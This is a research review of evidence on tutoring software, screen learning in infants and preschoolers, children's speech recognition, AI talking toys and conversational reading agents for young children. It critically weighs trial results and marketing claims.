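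Carnegie Learning announced the findings less cautiously, under the headline *Rare Government Study Concludes Curriculum Doubles Student Algebra Gains* (2013). An extra 0.2 doubles a year's learning only if pupils normally gain 0.2 in a year, the bottom of the range the Taipei researchers assumed. The release also reported an average improvement of eight percentile points, but that is the second-year figure for high schools. Over both years the average effect was 0.08, or about three percentile points.

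Results were probably better in the second year because teachers had learned how to use the course. Kulik and Fletcher describe an earlier geometry study in which pupils of a teacher who had used the software before gained 0.96, while pupils of two newcomers did slightly worse than the comparison group. The newcomers graded papers while the class worked at the computers. The experienced teacher walked around, helping pupils who were stuck and giving others harder questions. The study had only three teachers, so he may simply have been better at the job, but experience with the software is a believable explanation.

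Israni and colleagues examined the software's logs from 18 of the high schools that used the course. The typical pupil spent 33 hours on the software and solved 309 problems in the first year, compared with 24 hours and 228 problems in the second. Teachers also moved pupils on before they had met the program's standard for mastering a section, and did so more often in the second year. The effect was therefore larger in the year when pupils used the software less and followed its plan less closely. Yet Israni and colleagues estimate that moving pupils on early probably lowered their scores, so something else must have more than offset that loss.

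Changes in the classroom may explain the result. Teachers with the new course reported more group work and more presentations by pupils than teachers in the comparison schools. K-12 Dive, an education news site, noted RAND's caution that the trial could not separate the effect of the software from that of the whole program. The 0.21 effect therefore reflects the combination of software, textbooks, training and changed teaching.

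The Clearinghouse found four smaller studies of the same algebra course that met its standards and measured algebra, and their results were mixed. Two found positive effects, 0.49 in Pittsburgh and 0.38 in Oklahoma, and Steve Ritter, Carnegie Learning's chief scientist, co-authored both. The two without company authors found effects of −0.18 in Hawaii and −0.23 in a national study, though neither was statistically significant. The average effect, including the RAND trial, was 0.11.

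### What the seller of a chatbot tutor can borrow

The most useful lesson for chatbot companies from this research is that checking pupils' work as they go may help them learn. VanLehn found an effect of 0.76 for systems that respond to each step and 0.31 for those that respond only to the final answer. The two figures come from different sets of studies, so feedback may not explain the whole gap. Worked examples also look promising. In the analysis by Leite and colleagues, whether a system offered them was the best predictor of its effect, although the top five predictors together explained at most about a quarter of the variation.

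The research gives less support to the common belief, described in VanLehn's 2012 lecture slides, that tutoring works better the more often tutor and student interact. In his 2011 review, systems that discussed the reasoning within a single step had an effect of 0.40, compared with 0.76 for simpler systems. When Kulik and Fletcher looked only at comparisons with conventional teaching, the two kinds did about equally well. Neither review suggests that a chatbot would teach better just because it can discuss every detail of a problem.

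AutoTutor's trials are the closest precedent. Its results against conventional teaching were often good, though mostly with university students. Kulik and Fletcher also collected six reports, most of them on AutoTutor, in which the comparison students read material drawn from the system or watched recordings of other people's sessions. The median effect in these reports was only 0.24. One of the six tested 342 pupils in grades 8 to 11 and found an effect of 0.04. Pupils who watched someone else's session learned about as much as those who had the conversation themselves, so most of the benefit may have come from the explanations. The session lasted only 37 minutes, however, and over a school year having to answer might do more to keep pupils paying attention.

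The claim "as good as a human tutor" has a real source, but it is harder to apply to chatbots. VanLehn's review put the effect of human tutoring at 0.79 and that of step-by-step systems at 0.76, and the Penn Center for Learning Analytics' *Intelligent Tutoring Systems* web page still puts an equals sign between them. The human figure comes from only ten studies, and it drops to 0.68 without one of the two behind Bloom's famous result. More importantly, the software in the comparison used a tested method to tell right steps from wrong ones and gave hints that people had written and checked. A chatbot tutor may have neither. A company can add these parts, and the algorithm in the Taipei trial, which chose each student's next problem, is a modern version of the outer loop. The company would then need to run a trial of its own product.

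Carnegie Learning has more reason than a chatbot company to cite the old results. Its *2023 ESSA Math Research Report* (2023) cites the RAND trial to support the company's current courses, which still combine textbooks with software. But some of the pupils in that trial used a 2008 version of the program.

None of these companies can use much of this evidence to support claims about young children. The RAND trial involved pupils in grades 8 to 12, mostly aged 13 or older. In the review by Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper, the three elementary school samples had 84 pupils in total. More than half of the 77 effects that Leite and colleagues pooled come from elementary schools, but US elementary schools teach children up to about age 11, and the largest share of the effects comes from a program for children who can already read a passage of text.

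In *Effectiveness of Reading and Mathematics Software Products*, Dynarski, Agodini and colleagues (2007) tested 16 products in 132 US schools, including reading software for first graders, who are typically six or seven. They found no significant difference in test scores between classes with and without the software, in first grade or in any of the older groups. There are almost no trials of intelligent tutoring systems with younger children, since most four-year-olds can't read a hint or type a step.

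## How age changes what children learn from screens and talking toys

Young children who can't read yet can still watch and listen, so products for babies and preschoolers rely on video and speech. How much children learn from these depends heavily on their age. Infants and toddlers often fail to learn from a screen what they would readily learn from a person in the room, while older preschoolers can learn from both. A talking toy also has to understand a young child's speech before it can give a useful reply, which adds another difficulty.

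### The video deficit

The video deficit is the gap between what children learn from video and what they learn when taught the same thing face to face. Strouse and Samson (2021), in *Learning from video*, pooled 122 comparisons from 59 reports on children up to age six and found an average gap of about half a standard deviation. That means children who learn in person would score at the 69th percentile on a test where children who learn from video score at the 50th (Education Week, 2020). In these studies, the gap shrank as children got older and was largest in tasks where a child has to find a hidden object.

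Strouse and Samson warn that publication bias may have inflated their average gap of half a standard deviation. Langcog's *Video deficit* data page lists 3,004 children across the 122 comparisons, or about 25 in each. Studies this small often produce large gaps by chance, and journals are more likely to publish large gaps than small ones.

One of the best-known experiments is about speech sounds. Young infants can hear differences between consonants in any language, but between 6 and 12 months they lose much of this ability for languages they don't hear. Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003), in *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy*, randomly assigned 32 American nine-month-olds to 12 sessions with native speakers of either Mandarin or English. In each 25-minute session, an adult read children's books and played with toys in front of one to three infants, making eye contact and using their names.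 The researchers later played each infant a repeating Mandarin syllable and switched on a mechanical toy as a reward if the infant turned toward the sound when its consonant changed.

The Mandarin group scored 65.7 percent on this test and the English group scored 56.7 percent, where guessing would give 50. The effect size, calculated from the published standard errors, is about 1.2. This is very large but imprecise, because only 21 of the 32 infants finished.

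Another 32 infants got the Mandarin sessions from a DVD, half with pictures and half with sound only. The speakers, books and toys were the same as in the live sessions, and the DVD infants heard more Mandarin, averaging about 50,000 syllables compared with 33,000. Yet the 28 who finished did no better than the infants who had heard only English. Attention may be part of the reason, since infants' attention averaged about 3.5 on a five-point scale with a live speaker, 2.8 with the video and 1.5 with sound alone. But it is unlikely to be the whole reason, because the infants who saw pictures paid more attention than those who only heard sound and still learned no more.

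A test of ordinary words is closer to what the sellers of baby videos promised than a test of Mandarin consonants. In *Do Babies Learn From Baby Media?*, DeLoache and colleagues (2010) had children aged 12 to 18 months watch a popular DVD at home several times a week for four weeks. These children learned no more of its words than a control group did. The children who learned most never saw the DVD, but their parents had tried to teach them the same words during everyday activities. Parents who liked the DVD tended to overestimate how much their children had learned from it, which is a good reason to be wary of testimonials.

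Babies can learn something from a screen, even if a month with a commercial DVD adds nothing noticeable to their vocabulary. Dayanim and Namy (2015), in *Infants learn Baby Signs from Video*, point out that earlier studies used common words, which infants also hear away from the screen. If the control group is learning the words anyway, a small benefit from the video is hard to detect. Dayanim and Namy tested hand signs instead, which gave them more control over what the infants saw, and found that infants did learn some signs from video.

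Young children may find it harder to learn from a screen partly because they don't see the picture well, but something else must also be involved. *Effects of screen exposure on young children's cognitive development* notes that a screen is dimmer than the real world, fills less of the child's view and lacks the depth that comes from seeing with two eyes. But the same review reports that six-month-olds copy an action from video as readily as from a live model, whereas 12-month-olds need twice as many demonstrations, even though eyesight improves over those months.

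Toddlers may not realize that a person on a screen is telling them something about the room they are in. In studies described in *Let's Chat* (Troseth, Strouse and colleagues, 2018), two-year-olds followed spoken directions to a hidden object about three times as often when the speaker was present as when she was on television. Infants also seem to learn that people on screens ignore them. After watching a recorded person, they responded less to someone who was trying to engage them over live video.

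Kuhl and colleagues suggest another reason, which matters for toys as well as screens. Their live speakers often looked at the picture or toy they were talking about, and infants of that age follow an adult's gaze. Following the speaker's gaze may help babies pick a word out of speech and work out which object it refers to.

### When the person on the screen can answer

Video chat lets researchers keep the screen and add responsive feedback (replies that depend on what the child has just said or done). Roseberry and colleagues (2014) did this with 36 toddlers aged 24 to 30 months in *Skype Me! Socially Contingent Interactions Help Toddlers Learn Language*. *Young Children Learning from Touch Screens* describes the procedure, in which an experimenter taught four made-up verbs, such as "meeping" for a turning action. Some toddlers met her in person and some over video chat. The rest watched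 a recording of her video chat with another child, so they got the same kind of lesson, but her replies were meant for that child.

The toddlers then watched two clips side by side, one of which showed the action, and heard "Where is *meeping*?" Only those taught in person or over video chat showed that they knew the verbs. The recording also had a friendly adult, a clear demonstration and natural speech, so the adult's live replies seem to have made the difference.

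Troseth and colleagues gave a harder task to 176 toddlers aged about 24 and 30 months, and got a less encouraging result. A speaker put one strange object in a bucket that the child couldn't see into and another in a transparent bin. She looked into the bucket and said she could see "a modi", and the child had to infer from her gaze that this was the name of the hidden object. A researcher then held out both objects and asked for the modi.

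Toddlers of both ages learned the word from a responsive speaker in the room. The older toddlers learned it even when the speaker in the room followed a script instead of responding to them. Neither age group learned it from a speaker on a screen, whether or not she responded to them.

The toddlers' experience with video chat may explain the difference. Roseberry's experimenter played with the children over video before teaching them, while Troseth's speaker went straight to the lesson, at a time when few families used video chat. In an earlier study that Troseth and colleagues describe, two-year-olds who first spent five minutes chatting and playing games with a woman on live video followed her directions about as well as children who heard them in person. Responsive feedback can help a toddler learn from a screen, but perhaps only after the toddler has learned that the person on it can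 respond.

Strouse and Samson pooled results across studies and found no difference in the size of the deficit between studies with live video and studies with recordings. Comparisons across studies mix different tasks and ages, so this doesn't overturn Roseberry's result, but it does weaken the case that responsiveness is the whole explanation.

Curio, which makes a talking plush toy called Gabbo, comes close to doing so. In its blog post *The Video Deficit Effect*, the company argues that screens aren't the issue and that "responsiveness is the real cause." It cites Kuhl's experiment and a 2008 study in which two-year-olds copied a person on a responsive video link as well as they copied someone in the room. It does not cite Troseth's experiment or the Strouse and Samson review. Curio admits that the science is unsettled and that the one robot study it mentions, which found no deficit in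 two-year-olds, is preliminary.

A plush toy avoids the problem of the flat picture. But in the experiments by Kuhl, Roseberry and Troseth, the responsive partner was an adult who could hear the child, see where the child was looking and keep a lesson in mind. Their results are a reason to test responsive toys, but they can't show that a toy responds well enough to teach.

### From about age three

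Preschoolers learn much more from video. *Exposure to Language in Video and its Impact on Linguistic Development*, a review of research on children aged 3 to 11, lists many experiments in which children learned new words from programs. In *Getting a Read on Ready To Learn Media*, Hurwitz (2019) pooled 45 evaluations, covering 24,624 children, of educational media for ages 2 to 8 that the US Department of Education had helped fund. The children gained the equivalent of about a month and a half of extra literacy learning, mostly in vocabulary and the sounds of words. This is good evidence for programs that educators designed to teach reading skills, but we can't infer much from it about other things children watch.

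Preschoolers may not need a real reply to learn from a screen. In *Blue's Clues* and similar shows, a character asks a question, pauses, and carries on as if the viewer had answered. *Preschoolers Benefit Equally From Video Chat, Pseudo-Contingent Video, and Live Book Reading* (2020) reports that a recorded reading with this kind of pretend response worked as well as a live one. If that holds up, a company that adds a language model to a story for four-year-olds should compare it with the same story using well-timed pauses, which cost almost nothing to add. Researchers have made a similar comparison with talking characters such as Elinor.

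### Being heard by a machine

For most children under about six, speech is the only practical way to hold a conversation with software, so the software has to recognize their words. Researchers measure how well it does this with the word error rate:

$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{\text{wrong words} + \text{missed words} + \text{added words}}{\text{words the child actually said}}$$

Because the software can add words that nobody said, the rate can exceed 100 percent.

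*Benchmarking Training Paradigms, Dataset Composition, and Model Scaling for Child ASR* (2025) reports error rates by age for Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recognition model. The medium-sized version had an error rate of 39.1 percent for ages 4 to 7, 13.5 percent for ages 8 to 10 and 15.2 percent for ages 11 to 15. If errors fell at random and each made one word wrong, the software would get a five-word sentence entirely right about 48 percent of the time for an eight-year-old but only 8 percent of the time for a five-year-old. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true shares are probably higher, but the gap between the ages would remain.

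Language also affects how accurately speech recognition works. In *Arabic Little STT* (2025), the best Whisper model got 66 percent of words wrong when transcribing Arabic-speaking children. *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026) found markedly more errors for children than for the adults talking with them, and the most errors for children with more severe signs of autism.

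Results are even worse for the youngest children. *BabAR* (2026) tested two existing systems on recordings of very young children, counting errors in single speech sounds instead of words. Both systems had error rates above 120 percent, compared with under 10 percent for adults reading aloud in clean conditions. This was partly because the systems also transcribed adults talking in the background, as a talking toy in a home might.

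Speech recognition is improving, however. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) describes an older study of children aged 3 to 5 in noisy preschool classrooms, in which the best system got 57.8 percent of words wrong. A newer method finds the stretches of speech in a recording and passes them to Whisper. In preschool recordings, its error rate was 15.0 percent for children and 14.7 percent for adults. None of these figures is the error rate of a particular toy, since Whisper first came out in 2022 and a company can train a newer model on children's voices. They are a reason to ask the seller for the toy's own error rate, measured with children of the right age in an ordinary room.

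Some speech recognition errors hardly matter, because a language model can often infer what a child meant from a garbled sentence. Errors matter more when the product is judging an answer. A reading coach will correct a child who was right if it misrecognizes the word, and will praise a misreading if it is too lenient.

Children also have to judge whether a toy's answers are true. *AI Toys are NOT Safe for Kids*, a November 2025 advisory from the advocacy group Fairplay, cites a 2017 study in which 75 percent of children aged 3 to 10 believed that Amazon's Alexa always tells the truth. That age range is too wide to show when children start to doubt a machine, and the study is older than today's chatbots. But if the figure is roughly right, many young users would accept a toy's mistakes as facts.

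Tutoring software can also depend on children knowing how to ask for help. A teenager who is stuck on an equation can press a hint button, but a four-year-old may not notice they are stuck or know what to ask. Curio's blog post points out that a live teacher can see when a child is stuck. When a child is silent, a toy that only listens can't detect whether the child is confused, thinking or in another room.

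### AI toys

Sales of AI toys are well ahead of any research on what the toys teach. JMIR, a publisher of digital health research, gives an estimate of 22 million sold worldwide in 2025, including 10 million designed for education. Klein (2026), in *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’*, reports a survey by the nonprofit Common Sense Media of 1,004 US parents with children up to age eight. Fifteen percent of the parents had already bought an AI toy or something like it, and 70 percent considered help with learning extremely or very important in such a toy.

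*A scoping review of children's play with GenAI toys* searched four databases for studies of generative AI toys for children aged five and under. Of 346 results, seven qualified. These mostly covered how to teach children about AI, how to design the toys and how people experience them. It found "little to no evidence" about the toys' effects on education or development.

On March 13, 2026, the University of Cambridge published what it calls the first systematic study of these toys and early development. According to the university's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*, researchers video-recorded 14 children playing with Gabbo at London children's centers, then interviewed each child and a parent. The children were 3 to 5 years old, according to Sim's *AI-Powered Toys Spark Child 'Psychological Safety' Concerns*. The researchers also surveyed early-years educators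 and held focus groups and workshops with practitioners and 19 leaders of children's charities. They kept the study small so that they could watch the play closely. They did not test what the children learned or use a comparison group.

Gabbo often failed to be a responsive partner. It ignored interruptions and mistook parents' voices for the child's, and several children became visibly frustrated. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad," the toy misheard, called itself a happy little bot and suggested they keep the fun going. Another three-year-old offered it an imaginary present. Gabbo said it couldn't open the present and changed the subject. An adult would probably have asked what was inside, giving the child a reason to say more.

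Even so, most of the parents and educators thought that AI toys could help children's communication, and one parent said, "If it's sold, I want to buy it." *Is it a friend, or is it a robot?* reports that people in the early-years sector saw a possible role for the toys in language but not in friendship. They also worried that only families who could afford the toys would benefit.

These hopes deserve to be taken seriously, because people who work with young children every day know how much some of them need practice in talking, and a toy is available when every adult is busy. Preschoolers can learn words from a recording, so some would quite plausibly learn words from a toy that talks with them. But this prediction is easy to mistake for a result. CHIA's *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026), a notice from another Cambridge research center, lists among the study's findings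 that such toys "could support language and communication development", but the study found only that people expected them to.

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (January 14, 2026) covers Grem (another Curio toy), a stuffed dinosaur called Bondu and the Miko 3 robot. Adult researchers talked to the toys through accounts set to ages 6 to 13 and often had to repeat themselves. When one tester mentioned sitting down next to Miko 3, the robot mistook this for a song title. Preschoolers would probably have even more trouble being understood. The toys also gave wrong answers confidently. Bondu said iron was the most abundant element in the Milky Way with a double-digit atomic number. The correct answer is neon, but few children or parents would catch the mistake.

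The most quoted result is that 27 percent of the toys' outputs were unsuitable for children. This is a serious safety finding, but the adults running the test deliberately raised subjects such as self-harm and drugs, so it is not the rate a family should expect in ordinary play. Common Sense contrasts it with the 4 percent of parents who said their child's toy had said something inappropriate, and concludes that the actual rate is much higher, but the two figures aren't comparable because one is a share of replies and the other a share of parents. Parents may still miss things, as a third of those whose children used AI toys weren't sure whether the toy had said anything inappropriate.

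Some toys also come with an app that shows parents reports on their child's interests or development. Common Sense found these reports unreliable. A child who asks a toy about dinosaurs all week may love dinosaurs, or may have discovered that the toy is good at answering questions about them. The app has not measured what the child learned in either case.

Common Sense recommends that children aged five and under have no AI toys. Its tests included no children and no accounts for that age group, so the advice rests mostly on general research on child development and on concerns about privacy and emotional attachment. Curio told Education Week that it builds its products around parents' permission and control.

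### No evidence of benefit, and evidence of no benefit

In an advisory endorsed by dozens of organizations and many researchers, Fairplay accuses toy companies of claiming to boost learning "despite no research", then calls the toys' educational benefits "minimal". Without research, nobody can know that the benefits are minimal. They might be zero or quite large, and they might differ between a two-year-old and a six-year-old. The University of Cambridge's *New project aims to understand how AI smart toys affect disadvantage*, written when the study began, was more accurate in saying there was little independent evidence "to support or refute" the companies' claims.

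For the baby DVD, by contrast, there is evidence of no benefit, at least for one DVD, one age group and the words tested. DeLoache and colleagues compared the vocabulary of children who were given the DVD with that of children who weren't, and found no gain. Susan Neuman of New York University limited her conclusion in the same way after a study of a product that claimed to teach babies to read. According to PsyPost's *Don't believe the hype* (2014), she said her team couldn't be certain that infants are unable to learn printed words, but that they clearly hadn't learned any from this product.

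Showing that a product has no benefit takes a large study. If the Cambridge researchers had given Gabbo to seven of their 14 children and an ordinary teddy bear to the other seven, then tested their vocabulary, the standard error of the effect size would have been about 0.53, so they could not have distinguished an effect of one standard deviation from chance. Even with 400 children, a result of zero would be compatible with a true effect between about −0.2 and 0.2 standard deviations, and 0.2 would be a respectable gain. Ruling out a gain of 0.1 would take around 1,600 children.

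Parents have to decide before the evidence is complete, but some outcomes are more likely than others. The research on video gives parents of children under two reason to expect little from any machine, although nobody has tested whether it applies to a plush toy that answers. For a four- or five-year-old, some vocabulary gain seems plausible if the toy interprets the child's speech correctly most of the time, but a company that states such a gain as fact is claiming something it hasn't measured.

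Fairplay's better argument is that talking toys take time away from other activities. In its advisory, Fairplay is most concerned about pretend play, in which the child has to invent both sides of the conversation. A trial could test this by comparing the AI toy with an ordinary one. It should also include a group of parents who are asked to talk with their children about the same things, because toddlers in the equivalent group of DeLoache's study learned the most words.

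## Experiments with spoken dialogue for children aged three to seven

In dialogic reading, a well-studied practice, an adult asks a young child questions during a story and builds on the child's answers. Several research groups have tested whether a smart speaker, a cartoon character or a robot can do the same. These experiments are the best evidence that software can teach young children by talking with them. Makers of talking toys have good reason to cite them, but in the most careful experiments, people had written every line the software spoke.

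### How a script imitates a parent

Dong, Chow and colleagues (2024) describe dialogic reading as four steps: prompt, evaluate, expand and repeat. A parent reading about three bears who smash a seashell might ask what the bears broke. If the child says "shell," the parent agrees, adds that it was their mother's blue seashell, and gets the child to repeat the longer version. *Dialogue with a conversational agent promotes children's story comprehension via enhancing engagement* (Xu, Aubele and Vigil, 2022) reports that programs that have adults read this way usually last four to eight weeks and have improved children's vocabulary and storytelling. The main argument for letting a machine help is that parents don't always have the time or the language skills to read this way.

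The interactive *Elinor Wonders Why* works in a similar way. *Artificial Intelligence Enhances Children's Science Learning from Television Shows*, by Xu, He and colleagues, describes a scene in which Elinor has tried several changes to a cardboard car and asks the viewer how she made it go faster. Speech recognition turns the child's answer into text. A second program sorts the text into one of several categories that the researchers prepared, such as the car's shape, color or engine, and Elinor gives the reply for that category. If the child mentions the shape, Elinor agrees and explains that a streamlined car goes faster. If the child gives a wrong answer or says "I don't know," she asks an easier question with the color, the cupholder and the shape as options. If the child misses again, she explains the answer. If the child stays silent, she offers encouragement, and if that fails, she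 explains a little more and the story goes on.

This design limits the harm from speech recognition errors. If the software mishears a right answer, the child gets an unnecessary second question and perhaps an explanation of something they already know. The software also only has to match what the child said to one of a few expected answers, so it can still classify a badly garbled sentence correctly if it recognized the word "shape."

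Preparing the categories takes work. Researchers tested nine questions for an earlier storybook-reading agent on 20 children over three rounds. They had expected children to describe the approaching weather as stormy or windy, but many answers were "scary", so they added that word to the accepted answers. After this tuning, the software's sorting of answers closely matched a human coder's, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Elinor's software also scored 0.88 in its own trial.

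### Reading with a smart speaker

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Same benefits, different communication patterns*, tested a storybook agent that spoke through a Google Home Mini. They randomly assigned 90 children aged three to six to hear the picture book *Three Bears in a Boat* in one of three ways. An adult read the story to 26 children without asking questions, and to another 31 while stopping to ask nine questions. The other 33 heard the story and the same questions from the speaker. Every child had a copy of the book to look at. The reading took about 20 minutes, and a researcher then asked ten new questions about the story.

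Children who talked with the speaker scored 0.44 standard deviations higher than those who only listened, and children who talked with the adult scored 0.64 higher. The difference of 0.20 between speaker and adult was not statistically significant (p = 0.29), and the researchers concluded that the speaker's conversation was as helpful as the adult's. The trial was too small to establish that, because the p-value implies a standard error of about 0.19. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.17 in the speaker's favor to 0.57 in the adult's.

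The 2022 paper covers 117 children and adds a fourth group, 27 children who heard the speaker read the story without asking anything. The other three groups are the same size as in the 2021 paper and have nearly identical vocabulary scores, so they are almost certainly the same children. It is safer to count the two papers as one experiment than as a result and its replication. These were the average scores, out of 23:

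| | Adult | Smart speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Story only | 9.9 | 8.7 |
| Story with questions and feedback | 11.2 | 11.6 |

Dialogue raised scores by 0.51 standard deviations across both kinds of reader. After adjustments for differences such as age and vocabulary, children who talked with the speaker scored 0.61 standard deviations higher than those who heard it read without questions, and 0.34 higher than those who heard an adult read without questions. The second gap narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). The 2021 paper, which used slightly different scoring and a different analysis, reported that gap as 0.44 and significant. These results give parents who already ask questions while reading no reason to use a speaker instead.

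The adult in the experiment was a researcher who followed the speaker's script and avoided extending the conversation. A parent could go beyond the script, for example by reminding a child of a family boat trip. The experiment therefore tested whether software can deliver a fixed script about as well as a person can, which is easier than matching a good parent. Xu and colleagues suggest using the speaker when no adult is available, not as a replacement for story time with parents or teachers.

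Children also said less to the speaker. On the harder questions, such as how the bears searched for the shell, they averaged 5.8 words to the speaker and 7.8 to the adult. This slightly weakens the case for using talking toys to give children practice in talking, although children reading with the speaker also made fewer remarks unrelated to the story.

### The *Elinor Wonders Why* trial

The trial of the interactive *Elinor Wonders Why* was larger and had a comparison group that the storybook experiment lacked. Xu and colleagues recruited 275 children at one charter school in the western US. Eight never took part, and another 21 dropped out, five to nine from each group, mostly because of illness or the summer break. The remaining 246 were a little over six years old on average. Nearly all were Hispanic or Latino, and they spoke both English and Spanish.

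Each child watched two 11-minute episodes, one about why a streamlined car goes faster and one about why snakes shed their skin. In the final sample, 86 children saw the ordinary broadcast and 81 saw the version in which Elinor responded to what they said. The other 79 saw a fixed-reply version, in which she asked the same questions, waited ten seconds and gave a general reply whatever the child said, much as Dora does in *Dora the Explorer*.

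Right after each episode, the children answered test questions that the researchers had written. Some tested recall and others tested transfer. Out of 45 points, children averaged 28.4 with the responsive Elinor, 26.9 with the fixed replies and 25.1 with the broadcast. After adjusting for age, language skills and earlier science knowledge, the researchers estimated these effects:

| Responsive Elinor compared with | Whole test | Recall | Transfer |
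|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary broadcast | 0.32 (p < 0.001) | 0.33 (p = 0.001) | 0.36 (p < 0.001) |
| Fixed replies | 0.16 (p = 0.046) | 0.19 (p = 0.056) | 0.15 (p = 0.13) |

The fixed-reply version also beat the broadcast by 0.17 (p = 0.04). So roughly half of the total benefit came from questions and pauses, without any AI.

The evidence that Elinor's responses helped is weaker. The researchers had left out four children with unusually low scores, two from the responsive version and two from the fixed-reply version. When they included these children, the advantage over fixed replies stayed about the same size, but its p-value rose from 0.046 to 0.06. The first value is not strong evidence and the second is only slightly weaker, so the two analyses support similar conclusions. Responsive feedback probably helped these children, but the trial leaves real doubt, especially about transfer.

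Part of the benefit may also have come from timing. The fixed-reply Elinor waited ten seconds after each question, and many children finished answering well before then, assumed she hadn't heard and repeated themselves. Xu and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment with *Mickey Mouse Clubhouse* that changed only the timing. Children answered 35 percent of Mickey's questions when he praised them after a fixed wait, and 73 percent when a hidden experimenter triggered the praise as soon as they finished speaking. Detecting when a child has stopped talking is much simpler than understanding the answer, so a character that detected only this would be a useful comparison in the next trial.

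The content of the replies probably matters too. Children watching the responsive Elinor corrected 54 percent of their wrong answers after her hints. In another experiment that Xu and colleagues cite, an experimenter secretly controlled Dora's replies. Preschoolers scored 0.69 standard deviations higher in math when Dora corrected their mistakes than when she asked questions without correcting mistakes.

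### Which children benefit

Ying Xu led both of these experiments, but a separate team in Beijing got a similar result. In *Chatbot dialogic reading boosts comprehension for Chinese kindergarteners with higher language skills*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 148 children from less well-off families to read with a chatbot or a person, with or without dialogue. The children were nearly six on average. Dialogue with the chatbot improved their story comprehension and word learning, and the chatbot supported them about as well as a person did.

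The comprehension benefit was larger for children with stronger language skills and did not depend on age or reading ability. This is plausible, because a child has to understand the question and put an answer into words before the software can help. It is a problem for products that promise to help children who are behind in language, since those children may benefit least. The California storybook experiment found no such pattern, but half of its children were at or above about the 83rd percentile in vocabulary, and few had weak language skills.

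Questions may also help some children and hinder others. In *Preschoolers' Mathematical Language Learning during Book Reading with an AI Voice Agent* (Kim, 2024), 66 preschoolers read a storybook three times with a voice agent. Some heard a math story with words such as "fewer" and "fewest," with or without questions, and others heard a story that wasn't about math. Children with weaker number skills tended to learn the words better when the agent asked questions and gave feedback, while those with stronger number skills benefited more from just listening. Number skills differ from language skills, so this doesn't contradict the Beijing result, but it is a reason not to assume that more interaction is always better.

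There is little evidence on whether age matters. Neither of Xu's experiments found a significant difference between younger and older children, but both were too small to rule one out. *AI vs. Parent*, a poster from an April 2026 conference, describes 150 home sessions over six weeks in which children aged 3.7 to 7.7 learned early literacy skills from a parent and from an agent built on a language model. The younger children learned better with their parents, while the older ones did equally well or better with the agent. Only ten children took part, so the finding is worth testing in a larger trial but is weak evidence on its own.

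### Robots and language models

*Let robots tell stories* (Wang, Law and Yeung, 2025) randomly assigned 81 children, five and a half years old on average, to hear stories from a robot, a tablet or a human instructor. Children understood the stories better with the robot than with the tablet, and paid more attention to the robot than to either alternative. Vocabulary did not differ significantly between the groups, so attention is a weak guide to learning here. A robot's novelty may also wear off at home.

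*Parent-led vs. AI-guided dialogic reading* (2025) provides the best evidence for a language-model reading partner. It reports a randomized trial with 67 children aged five to eight who were learning English as a foreign language. Some read an interactive e-book with an agent that asked questions and gave support, and the others read with a parent. The children who read with the agent did better on reading comprehension and about equally well on vocabulary and retelling the story, on both immediate and delayed tests. The children who read with a parent showed more feeling and talked more about the story.

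This result is encouraging for language models, and the delayed tests make it more convincing than same-day tests would. But the comparison may have favored the agent, because some parents were probably less fluent in English than the software. The agent also discussed a particular book, so the trial is only modest evidence for products that converse on any topic.

*An AI-Powered Project Approach to Fostering Children's Computational Thinking*, a classroom study presented in April 2026, compared a generative AI platform called WonderBuddy with traditional teaching among 76 children aged four and five. The platform had no significant overall advantage. The researchers report stronger benefits for four-year-olds, with an effect of 0.59 compared with 0.03 in the control group, but such subgroup results are often due to chance, especially without a clear overall effect. The study was also not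 a randomized trial.

### What happens after the first few sessions

Most of these experiments lasted one sitting or a few. In the *Elinor* trial, children saw 22 minutes of television and took each test immediately afterwards. The test questions differed from Elinor's but covered the same ideas, so children who had talked with her had already practiced what the test measured. As with tutoring software, the effect on a broader or later test would probably be smaller.

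In *We are stronger together*, Zeng, Geng and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 203 Chinese kindergartners, a little over five years old on average, to four ways of reading specially written math storybooks. Three groups read with a parent who asked questions, a robot that asked questions, or both together. In the comparison group, parents read with their children without prompts to ask questions. The program lasted four weeks, which is long for research of this kind, and the researchers tested the children before it, straight after it and again later.

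Reading with both a parent and a robot produced the largest gains in mathematical language and in number skills, and the gains lasted until the delayed test. Children who read with the robot alone also learned more mathematical language, but their gains were smaller and did not extend to number skills, which are broader and further from what the storybooks taught. A research assistant operated the robot by remote control in the sessions that parents joined, so families can't simply buy the arrangement that worked best.

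If software works best alongside a parent, it may not need to talk with the child. *Chat2Learn-AI RCT*, a trial registered by University of Chicago researchers, will send low-income parents personalized prompts for talking with their children. The researchers plan to include 1,000 preschool and kindergarten participants and to finish at the end of 2027.

The most useful new trial of talking characters would take place at home and test children again after a delay. Overdeck Family Foundation's *Evaluating the Impact of AI-Enhanced Interactive STEM Media* describes such a trial, led by Xu, with about 200 children aged four to eight. It compares interactive episodes with the ordinary broadcasts and measures knowledge and transfer immediately and one month later. It has no fixed-reply group, so a positive result would not show how much of the benefit came from Elinor-style responses and how much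 from questions and pauses. *The effects of interactions with AI-enhanced media characters on learning computational thinking* describes a similar two-group comparison with 160 children for another PBS show, *Lyla in the Loop*.

### Why an open-ended toy needs its own trial

Every group in the *Elinor* trial saw the same episode, and the dialogue helped children learn more from it. Specialists chose the scientific idea, based the questions on national science standards and had PBS's science advisers check them. A company that sells a talking toy could argue that it offers the same kind of dialogue with a better language model. The toy does respond to the child, and responsive feedback is probably part of what helped in these experiments. But a toy that chats about whatever comes up has no episode to build on, so it would have to supply a good lesson as well as talk about it.

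The toy also has to handle harder conversations than Elinor does. Elinor's questions are about something the child has just watched, with a known right answer and a limited set of expected replies. A child who tells a toy about a dream could be saying almost anything. If the toy misrecognizes the child's words, it has no list of likely answers to check them against and no story to return to. The experiments also took place under good conditions. In the storybook experiment, for example, each child sat in a quiet area at school and first practiced with simple questions about their age and favorite color.

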